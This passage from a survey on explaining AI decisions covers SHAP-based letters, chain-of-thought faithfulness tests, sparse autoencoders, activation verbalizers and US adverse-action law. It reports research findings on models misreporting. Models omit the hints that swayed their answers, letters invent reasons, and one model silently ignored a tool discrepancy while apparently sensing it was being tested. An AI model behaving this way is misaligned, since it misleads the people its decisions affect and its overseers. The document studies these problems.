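| Top sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Same evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of quoting the sentence. One question asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The quoted sentence also contained the fact that the engineer, Arthur Woolf, had invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804. GPT-4o mini's rewrite kept only the patent and added that the model "appears to rely on" this information. A follow-up question about 1804 would be easy to predict from the quotation but not from the rewrite.

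Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. This is probably right, but the way an explanation presents its information seems to matter too, at least for GPT-5 mini. The explanations in the second row contained everything in the first row plus one more word, yet they helped less with all three models.

The large gains for quoted sentences are also hard to interpret because, in the prompts that Hong and Roth print, GPT-5 mini does not see the passage. A quotation could therefore help by revealing facts that the other model had read, without showing how that model used them. Quoting a random sentence added 4.5 points for Llama, compared with 16.9 for the top sentence. The attribution evidently picked out something useful, but a sentence that answers one question about a passage may be more likely than a random one to answer a similar question.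 The gain also shrank when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions instead of GPT-5 mini. The top sentence then added only 3.9 points for Llama, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9.

Facts about the passage probably explain much of the success of step-by-step reasoning as well. One follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5 mini first guessed 1890. After seeing the model's reasoning, including the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Any model that read the passage carefully would also give no answer, so one model's reasoning should help predict what other models will answer.

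Hong and Roth tested this by swapping reasoning between models. Mistral's reasoning improved predictions about Qwen by 21.8 points, nearly as much as Qwen's own reasoning did. On average across all the swaps, another model's reasoning provided about 91% of the benefit of the model's own. Most of what made the reasoning predictive was therefore not specific to the model that produced it.

In a separate test, they trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three, with or without explanations in its training material. When answering new questions, this student saw the passage but no explanations. Training on attributions made almost no difference (−1.0 to 0.2 points). Training on step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points for Llama but only 3.3 for Mistral, where explanations written after the answer added 4.3. The student already had the passage, which may be why quotations from it no longer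 helped.

### Plausible falsehoods in letters about decisions

A quotation is not enough to explain a loan refusal, because the applicant will want to know whether each fact counted for or against them. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested whether language models state this correctly. They trained models to predict bad loans, staff departures, failing students and failed bar exams, and chose 100 people from each dataset who had received an unfavourable decision. Five language models then each wrote to these people. For each letter, the language model received the person's details, the averages among accepted people, and the three features with the largest SHAP scores.

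The letters almost always mentioned the right features, but they sometimes got the direction wrong, meaning whether a feature helped or hurt the person's case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4%, and GPT-4o mini only 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the letter presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a "plausible falsehood". For example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour in the loan model, which sounds wrong to most people, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly.

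Some letters contained invented reasons. For a third of the students, all three of the largest scores pointed towards passing, but the system still assigned remedial classes because its threshold for assigning them was low. The language models therefore had to explain an unfavourable decision using only favourable evidence. Two of them described strengths as risks, and wrote to students who had never failed a class that their record showed past "challenges". This was partly a result of the instructions, since an honest letter would have had to state that the three main factors did not explain the decision.

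These errors affected women more than men. The model for staff departures treated one to five years of experience as favourable, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 letters, on the grounds that longer experience shows commitment. More women than men had this amount of experience, so the letters gave the right direction for the most important feature to 70% of men but only 37% of women. Hiding people's sex from the language model would not have solved the problem, because the errors came from how it treated their years of experience.

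Hiding other facts helped. The prediction model for students did not use their health, and the prompt made this clear. Even so, GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 44% of letters when it was told that a student's health was bad, compared with 2% when it was given a different label. In nearly half of its mentions of health, it claimed that health affected the outcome. A student who received such a letter might complain that the prediction model had discriminated against them, even though it never had their medical details.

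### Different texts for different readers

The same scores can also lead to different texts for different readers. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. It stores the prediction, the patient's details and the SHAP scores on a card that stays the same for all three groups. One language model plans the text for a given reader, a second writes it, and a third compares the draft with the card and can trigger up to two revisions.

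The reviewing model checks each draft for invented facts, effects stated in the wrong direction, claims about causes, medical advice and unsuitable language. It sent back one draft for a patient because the writing model had listed high blood pressure and gender under the heading "Why the model said that", although both had lowered the predicted risk of stroke.

Musicco and colleagues then used fixed rules and another language model to extract the values, directions and order of the features from the finished texts, and compared the results with the card. The texts for clinicians and data scientists scored close to perfect when the language model did the extracting. The texts for patients intentionally contained no exact values, but they also scored only 0.70 for direction, compared with 0.99 for texts produced by a single prompt that asked a language model to write for a patient. The reviewed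 patient texts may have left some directions unclear rather than reversed them, but patients need to know the direction either way.

Three other language models nevertheless ranked the reviewed patient texts first among texts from 14 systems. They preferred the texts that preserved less of the evidence, which is a good example of how a text can be more fluent but less faithful. In a small survey, five lay readers gave the patient texts 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable and 3.0 for increasing their trust. The survey included no texts from other systems for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the extra steps helped.

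For patients, the system also moved features they might be able to change, such as body mass index, up the list by an average of 0.62 places, and moved features like age down by 0.31. Musicco and colleagues defend this as useful to patients, but it could also mislead them. A patient who sees body mass index first may conclude that it mattered most, and the new order makes that conclusion less reliable. The patient may also conclude that losing weight would lower the predicted risk, which SHAP scores do not support. A separate heading such as "Things you may be able to change" would avoid the confusion about importance.

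Other systems rely on similar checks. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one component extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the draft and compares them with the SHAP table, and another turns any mismatches into corrections for the writer. In principle, fixed rules can produce these corrections without a language model. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which explains predictions about how well chemicals dissolve, adapts a sanity check. Its developers used the same prompt to have a language model write explanations from a trained model's evidence and from an untrained model's evidence. The two sets agreed very little, so the language model was not just repeating general chemistry. The test shows that the texts depend on the evidence but not that they describe it correctly, although the developers call them strictly faithful on this basis.

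A comparison of values, directions and ranks can also miss unsupported claims. Suppose the letter to our applicant contains the sentence, "Your debt raised your risk, because people with heavy debts tend to be careless with money." The direction is right, so the sentence would pass, although the evidence doesn't support the part about carelessness. A reviewer that looks for unsupported claims might catch it. But all these checks compare the text with the SHAP scores, not with the model being explained, so a letter could match the scores and still leave the applicant unable to tell the AND lender from the OR lender.

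### What stated reasoning leaves out

A language model that makes a decision can also explain it in its own words. Unlike a letter based on SHAP scores, this **self-explanation** comes from the system that made the decision, but the model's stated reasoning can still omit what changed its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to the prompt, for instance by making option (A) the right answer to every example question. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the reasoning gave other grounds.

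Many researchers now use a version of this test, and *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful one. The researchers choose open-ended questions that a model answers correctly, then add a hint that points to a wrong answer. Because the questions are open-ended, the model is unlikely to arrive at the hinted answer by chance. Whenever the model switches to that answer, another language model checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If the hint changes 50 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 20 of them, the score is 40%.

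In 2025, Anthropic ran a hint test on two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to TechRepublic's *Which Two AI Models Are 'Unfaithful' at Least 25% of the Time*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found a gap of 50 percentage points between the highest and lowest acknowledgment rates. Models also seemed less likely to acknowledge hints that involved social pressure, such as deferring to an authority.

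These percentages also depend on the method used to classify the reasoning. Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning from 12 open-weight models. A keyword search classified 74.4% as acknowledging the hint, a combination of keywords and a language model classified 82.6% that way, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7%. The difference between these figures and the 25% and 39% from 2025 therefore does not show that models have become more honest.

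Users often see even less than the researchers do, because many products hide the reasoning or show only a summary. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint. The two diverged in 55.4% of cases, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. So a developer who reads the full reasoning may learn what influenced a decision while the person affected by it does not.

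Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text can't include everything that happens in a large network. Much of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half of it for some models. With more computation, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning up to 90% of the time in some settings. A hint can also affect the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it.

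This is a fair objection to calling every omission a lie, but an omission can still mislead someone who relies on the explanation. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess applications, and a foreign-sounding surname tips one towards refusal. If the explanation mentions only debt and income, each sentence in it may be true, but the applicant will assume that nothing else mattered. Whether researchers call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete, the applicant won't learn from it about their best ground for complaint.

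Training models to do well on a test of faithfulness may not fix the problem. Sun trained models to improve on one measure of faithful reasoning and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to others. Some of these measures test whether changing the written reasoning changes the answer. Another tests whether the answer changes when the model is made to forget the knowledge behind a step.

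### How much self-explanations reveal about the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think that hint tests are becoming less useful anyway, because the strongest models seldom fall for the hints. They measure instead how much a self-explanation improves predictions about similar cases. In one example, a language model assesses a patient for heart disease and explains its answer. Another model then predicts what the first would answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is

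$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of the 20 points available, so the NSG is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases came from real datasets on topics like diabetes, income and staff departures, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Self-explanations helped with every model, and scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Larger models did better within some families of small models, but the leading commercial models showed no clear trend.

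To test whether a sensible explanation from any model would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better for every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which does no separate reasoning that its explanations could copy. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

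The advantage is real but small. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so the substitute gave 88% of the benefit. For the other families it gave between 91% and 95%. Hong and Roth found a similar result when they swapped reasoning between models, although their tasks were very different. The shared part may still be faithful, because models trained on similar data may well decide on similar grounds. But a high predictiveness score is mostly evidence that an explanation gives good general grounds for the answer, and only a small part of it is evidence of self-knowledge.

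The averages also include some bad failures. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the related case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation was fluent and sounded principled, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would choose to go straight on again.

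A more direct approach is to ask the model for an explanation that researchers can test on it. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2026) had four open-weight models classify film reviews and look for signs of forced labour in news articles, then pick out the words that supported their answers. Masking these words reduced a model's preference for its answer at least as much as masking words that people had picked. Masking the first few words the models picked also had a larger effect than masking the words that gradient-based attribution methods ranked highest.

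However, the comparison with attribution methods was not quite fair, because Brandl and Eberle ordered the self-selected words by how much masking each one affected the model. Masking the words in random order had a weaker effect. They also found that attribution methods often gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens a text. Those scores may be correct, because the model needs the marker to work properly, but they don't help a reader who wants to know why an article was classified as reporting forced labour.

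*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) also used explanations that can be tested on the model, such as an edited text that should change its answer. The results varied so much by model and task that the paper advises against trusting self-explanations in general. It adds that we have no reason to trust free-form explanations more just because we can't test them this way.

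Researchers can also combine attributions with self-explanations. Sun used highlighted parts of the input to guide a language model while it wrote its explanation. One fact-checking system explains why the model is uncertain by pointing to passages that agree or conflict with each other. Its explanations did better on automatic tests of faithfulness, and people generally rated them as more helpful and less repetitive. Other researchers start from different evidence and train models to describe internal activations in words.

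### What people can do with a self-explanation

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and take suitable action. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable.

They doubt the faithfulness of self-explanations partly because they think language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found suggests that models have some access. Their stronger reasons for doubt are that asking for an explanation can change the answer and that models tend to write what users want to hear. They also criticise tests that remove words from the input, because a language model may still predict that a review is positive after every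 positive word has been removed, by relying on what it learned in training. That result might mean that the explanation was wrong, or only that the altered text was too strange to be a fair test.

Herrewijnen and colleagues still require explanations to be faithful as well as actionable, because they hold that people cannot safely act on unfaithful ones. This is in some tension with one of their recommendations, which is to treat self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as accounts of how the model decided. For example, a language model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

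The tension disappears if we separate what different people want to do. The doctor can check each argument against the patient's test results, and a good argument remains good even if it didn't influence the model. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the model has reasons of its own. But a loan applicant who wants to know what led to a refusal isn't helped by an excellent argument for refusing the loan if the model's decision was based on something else.

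Fluent explanations can mislead even a doctor. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's self-explanations persuasive even though its answer was wrong. They suggest having several language models argue for different conclusions, so that the person deciding sees more than one convincing case. This should make it harder to accept the first answer without thinking, but it gives a busy doctor more to read, and the doctor will still need to check the arguments against the patient's records.

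## Explanations drawn from a model's internal features

Developers who want to know what led a language model to an answer can study the numbers it computed while producing that answer, as well as the model's own account. At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. People cannot interpret these lists directly, so researchers have developed methods that find and name patterns in activations.

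### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To make a probe for legal language, they train it to distinguish activations from contracts and activations from other texts. They choose the concept beforehand, when they label the texts. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about whether a text uses legal language, but as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out, the model may not use that information. A probe might detect applicants' sex from the activations of a lender's model even though sex makes no difference to any decision, so a regulator would be wrong to treat the probe's success as proof of discrimination.

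Researchers use a **sparse autoencoder** to find patterns that they did not choose in advance. It is a second network, which they train to rebuild each activation *h* from a small number of fixed directions *dᵢ*:

$$h\approx\sum_i a_i\,d_i$$

Each direction is called a feature, and its strength *aᵢ* is how active the feature is. For any given activation, most of the strengths are zero. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that training rewards only rebuilding the activation accurately from few directions, so a feature need not mean anything to a person. Somebody labels the feature afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is most active. If these are full of "hereinafter" and "the undersigned", the label might be "legal language".

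A language model can do much of the work of checking labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a prompt for this. The language model receives a label and a list of text snippets, with the words where the feature is most active marked. It checks whether the label fits the marked words in each snippet and rates how specific the label is. The prompt includes a warning against vague labels such as "important words".

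A label can pass this check and still be wrong. "Legal language", "formal English" and "old-fashioned words" would all fit a set of contracts, and separating them would require other texts, such as sermons or casual emails between lawyers. According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI researchers who introduced automated labelling in 2023 conceded that their test had this weakness. The features themselves also depend partly on chance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites research in which sparse autoencoders with different random starting points produced different sets of features.

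In **circuit analysis**, researchers trace how features affect one another and the output. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' graph suggested that a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label "Texas" had been wrong, the experiment would probably have exposed the mistake. One limitation is that the features belonged to a substitute model trained to imitate Haiku, although the researchers measured the effect on Haiku itself. Each graph also took a lot of human work.

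### One feature from examples to test

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen follow a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, from examples to a label to a test.

The researchers asked the model questions such as "what fascinates you?" and looked at the answers in which the feature was most active. These typically began "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...". This step assumes that the strongest examples are representative of what the feature does in general.

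They gave the feature the working label "AI self-disclaimer", which assumes the disclaimer is what matters about those answers. When they repeated the labelling blind on the same answers, they got two more labels.

**Test.** They steered the model, which means adding a multiple *c* of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+c\,\hat d$$

Here *d̂* is the direction scaled to length one. This step assumes that pushing the activations along a direction imitates what happens when the feature becomes more active by itself. Researchers often push at only one strength, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried several and collected 96 answers at each to questions such as "Are you sentient?"

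| Strength *c* | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The left half of the table fits the label, because subtracting a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers. But in the right half, adding the feature also reduced them, which does not fit the label. At +500, the model answered the question about sentience by describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

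Some of this effect may come from damage to the model's output, since only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. A feature with a similar label in another small model, Gemma-2-2B, gives clearer evidence because subtracting it left the text about as fluent as before. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as one would expect from the label, but the share written in a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, which one would not expect from the label.

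Nobody can tell from this how common such surprises are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no other clean switch from one style to another, but strong steering damaged the text so much that they could easily have missed some.

Labels for single features can also miss what several features do together. Three of the Qwen features had labels about the philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. The model could still write recipes when the researchers subtracted any one of them. When they subtracted all three, a recipe for tomato soup listed "Tomato Vc. 100+" as its primary ingredient. Such meaningless codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, but in none of 360 when the researchers subtracted other sets of three features. The labels would not lead a reader to expect this effect on recipes.

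Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that even high-confidence explanations of neurons had little causal efficacy. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites studies in which the effect of steering varied with the prompt and was sometimes the opposite of what the researchers intended. Researchers therefore have to test claims about what activates a feature separately from claims about how the feature affects the output.

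### Describing activations in words

A newer method produces text from an activation without a list of labelled features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they trained pairs of language models for this at Anthropic. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and predicts the activation from it. Training rewards the pair when the prediction *ĥ* is close to the real activation *h*. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

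$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The versions for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure does not require the description to be true or even readable. The descriptions are in English because both models first learn from Claude's summaries of the texts, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from departing from that style.

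The descriptions have some connection with what the model does. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the verbalizer's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making similar changes. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

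Šekrst and Geld object that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its contents. Even a false description could identify an activation if the reconstructor had learned to decode it.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports this objection. The researchers trained a pair of models for Qwen2.5-7B, starting from deliberately false descriptions written by Claude. This pair explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal pair, although 99.3% of its claims did not fit the text. Even for the normal pair, the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during training for reconstruction. Training does remove falsehoods that don't help reconstruction. When the researchers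 had Claude work a love of ancient Carthage into the starting descriptions, nearly all of it soon disappeared.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful and accurate the descriptions are for four open-weight models, using verbalizers that Anthropic released. One language model answered questions about a text, such as its topic or tense, after reading only the description. Another compared the description's claims with the text.

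| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A mostly false description can still be useful because its errors are often close to the truth. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis. A reader would still learn from the description that the text was about somebody's real name.

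Descriptions seem to be more accurate for larger models. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the text supported 64% of the claims about themes in Anthropic's descriptions for Opus 4.6, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends that researchers studying sparse autoencoders also sort claims by reliability.

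More training does not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, and in three models that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. Another problem is that some correct information does not increase the reward. Suppose an activation can point north, south, east or west, all equally likely. Correctly narrowing this down to "east or west" is informative, but it doesn't improve the best single guess, because the two directions cancel out when averaged. Lek and colleagues devised a reward that does reward such information, and it slowed the growth of unsupported claims without eliminating them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, but found that long training could make the descriptions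 worse for some auditing tasks.

All these percentages come from comparing descriptions with the text the model was reading, not with its computation. A claim about what the model predicts will come next might be correct even if nothing in the text supports it. Users are most interested in claims about the model itself, and reading the text can't show whether those are true.

### Building the explanation in

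*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* blames these difficulties on the way people train models. Standard training rewards only good predictions. It gives a model no reason to compute with variables that people understand, or to respond sensibly when part of the input is missing. Post-hoc methods then search for structure that training never created. Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, therefore trained a language model called Steerling-8B to support three kinds of attribution:

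- to the input, showing which tokens affected the output;
- to concepts, showing which topics that people recognise contributed to the output, and how much;
- to training data, showing which training texts most resemble the output in the model's own representation.

The concepts came from text. A language model tagged 44 million passages, software grouped the tags into about 33,700 concepts with names and descriptions, and an automatic annotator then labelled the training data. Steerling learned to predict these labels as well as missing words. Just before producing its output, it replaces its last activation with a sum:

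$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

Here *k̂* is the part made up of named concepts, *û* the part made up of unnamed concepts that form during training, and ε the remainder. The score of each possible output word is a linear function of this sum, so anyone with the model can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to that score.

This exactness covers only the step from concepts to output. An ordinary opaque network determines which concepts are active, and Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand all of it. If the AND lender and the OR lender both used such models, a concept called "high-risk borrower" might account for both refusals. The applicant would still not know whether paying off the debt would help.

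The input scores have a different weakness. They come from Integrated Gradients, which uses points partway between the mask and the actual word, and Steerling's training covered both ends of that path but not the points in between. Because Steerling trains on texts with masked words, it has learned what to do when a word is missing, which is an advantage over methods that substitute something the model has never seen. Masking a word completely and running the model again would therefore be a safer test.

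The attribution to training data shows only similarity. Guide Labs does not claim that the retrieved texts caused the output.

Steerling has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while three of the five comparable models scored above 50%. In experiments with smaller models, the loss in performance from adding concepts did not grow with scale. That is encouraging, but Steerling is small by current standards, and these experiments do not show how much performance a leading commercial model would lose.

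### When a concept means more than its name

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling's output scores on average. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so it does not show that 87.6% of an output has an explanation people can read.

The names of the concepts seem sensible to people. Annotators saw lists of words typical of the texts tagged with a concept, and in 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable idea. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, they rated the company's names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50. But the lists came from the training texts, so this study does not test whether the trained model uses a concept as its name suggests. To assess that, a language model compared each name with the words that the concept makes more likely, and gave an average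 rating of 3.77 out of 5.

A concept can have an accurate score and a misleading name. In an example from the paper, a concept called "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Its score correctly predicts how the output will change if someone turns the concept down. But Herbert, the manager in the hiring example, would read that "sports" had counted against April and might not suspect sex discrimination. Guide Labs uses training penalties to discourage such leakage, though it does not show that they prevent it. The labels on sparse autoencoder features have the same problem, but in Steerling the name comes first and the model then learns a variable to match it.

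Steering also showed that, after the main phase of training, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. Additional training with injected concepts raised the average score for expressing the intended concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. On a measure that combined this score with fluency, the improved model scored 1.15, compared with 1.16 for the earlier version when the researchers simply put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

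### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even a perfectly faithful explanation depends on which model the lender trained. Suppose every past applicant with high debt had also missed payments, and nobody else had. A model that uses only debt and a model that uses only missed payments would be equally accurate on these past applicants. SHAP would attribute a refusal by the first model to debt and a refusal by the second to missed payments, and both explanations would be faithful.

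*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that this makes post-hoc explanations arbitrary even when they are faithful. It responds by fixing the list of concepts and the form of the sum before training, so that every model's explanations use the same terms. Models would then be easier to compare, but their explanations could still conflict, because two training runs might give weight to different concepts on the list.

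An applicant who asks why a lender's model refused a loan only needs to know about that model, because it made the decision. But other models can matter when the applicant acts on the explanation. An applicant who pays off a debt because the first model counted it against them may still be refused if the lender has since switched to a model that uses missed payments.

### What developers can check and others cannot

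Internal evidence can help developers even when it falls well short of Guide Labs' standard for faithfulness, because they can investigate what it suggests. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had inferred, from weak evidence, that the user's native language was not English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with answers still in the original language. Once they had found the faulty data, it mattered little whether every description was accurate.

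In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and circuit analysis supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. A regulator who read only the word "deception" might easily have concluded that the model had planned to deceive.

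Even specialists can disagree about what such descriptions mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in the activations that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, although the model did not say so. These signs became less frequent when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a feature that responds to artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way, whether or not the model had any belief about being tested.

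People outside the laboratories are more likely to encounter simplified accounts of these methods. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural language autoencoders*, has a section headed "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat such text as testimony, or take the fact that it doesn't mention a problem as proof that there is none.

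There is little evidence on how well other stakeholders would understand these explanations. Language models did most of the judging in these studies, and the annotators in Guide Labs' study named concepts rather than using an explanation to deal with a decision. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to classify about 2,000 papers and found that researchers outside language technology rarely used explanations of internal components. Those researchers preferred tools such as SHAP and LIME, probably because the software is easy to use.

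More basically, a refused applicant can change their debts but not the model's activations, so learning that a feature labelled "financial strain" had led to the refusal would not tell them what to change.

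## Credit refusals and other decisions where the law requires reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses a credit application must either state its "principal reasons" or tell the applicant they can ask for them. Lenders usually state them in a letter called an adverse action notice. Congress introduced this duty in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The duty applies whether a person or a model makes the decision.

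According to Shanklin and colleagues, lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. Lawmakers also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so they could improve their credit record or correct mistakes in it. A notice may serve only one of these purposes. For example, a lender could show convincingly that it had ignored an applicant's sex without helping the applicant find a misreported debt.

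### What a notice must contain

*Comment for 1002.9* is part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It requires that the stated reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary sets no number of reasons, but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

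A "reason" in this law is therefore a factor that the lender used. The lender does not have to show that the factor was a good ground for refusal, and the duty applies whether or not models have reasons in the philosophical sense. But the requirement that the stated reasons be accurate is close to what researchers call faithfulness.

Lenders can select reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average score of either all applicants or those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. Comparing scores is easy with a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. In a model that combines factors in more complex ways, a factor such as the debt ratio has no points of its own, so the lender needs another way to give it a number, such as SHAP or a similar method.

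### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed such a procedure at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The lender chooses a reference, meaning the profile of an applicant it would approve. It then divides the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors. The scores are log-odds, a rescaling of the probability of default. With two factors, the contribution of factor 1 is

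$$E_1=\tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1^D,x_2^D)-f(x_1^A,x_2^D)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1^D,x_2^A)-f(x_1^A,x_2^A)\bigr]$$

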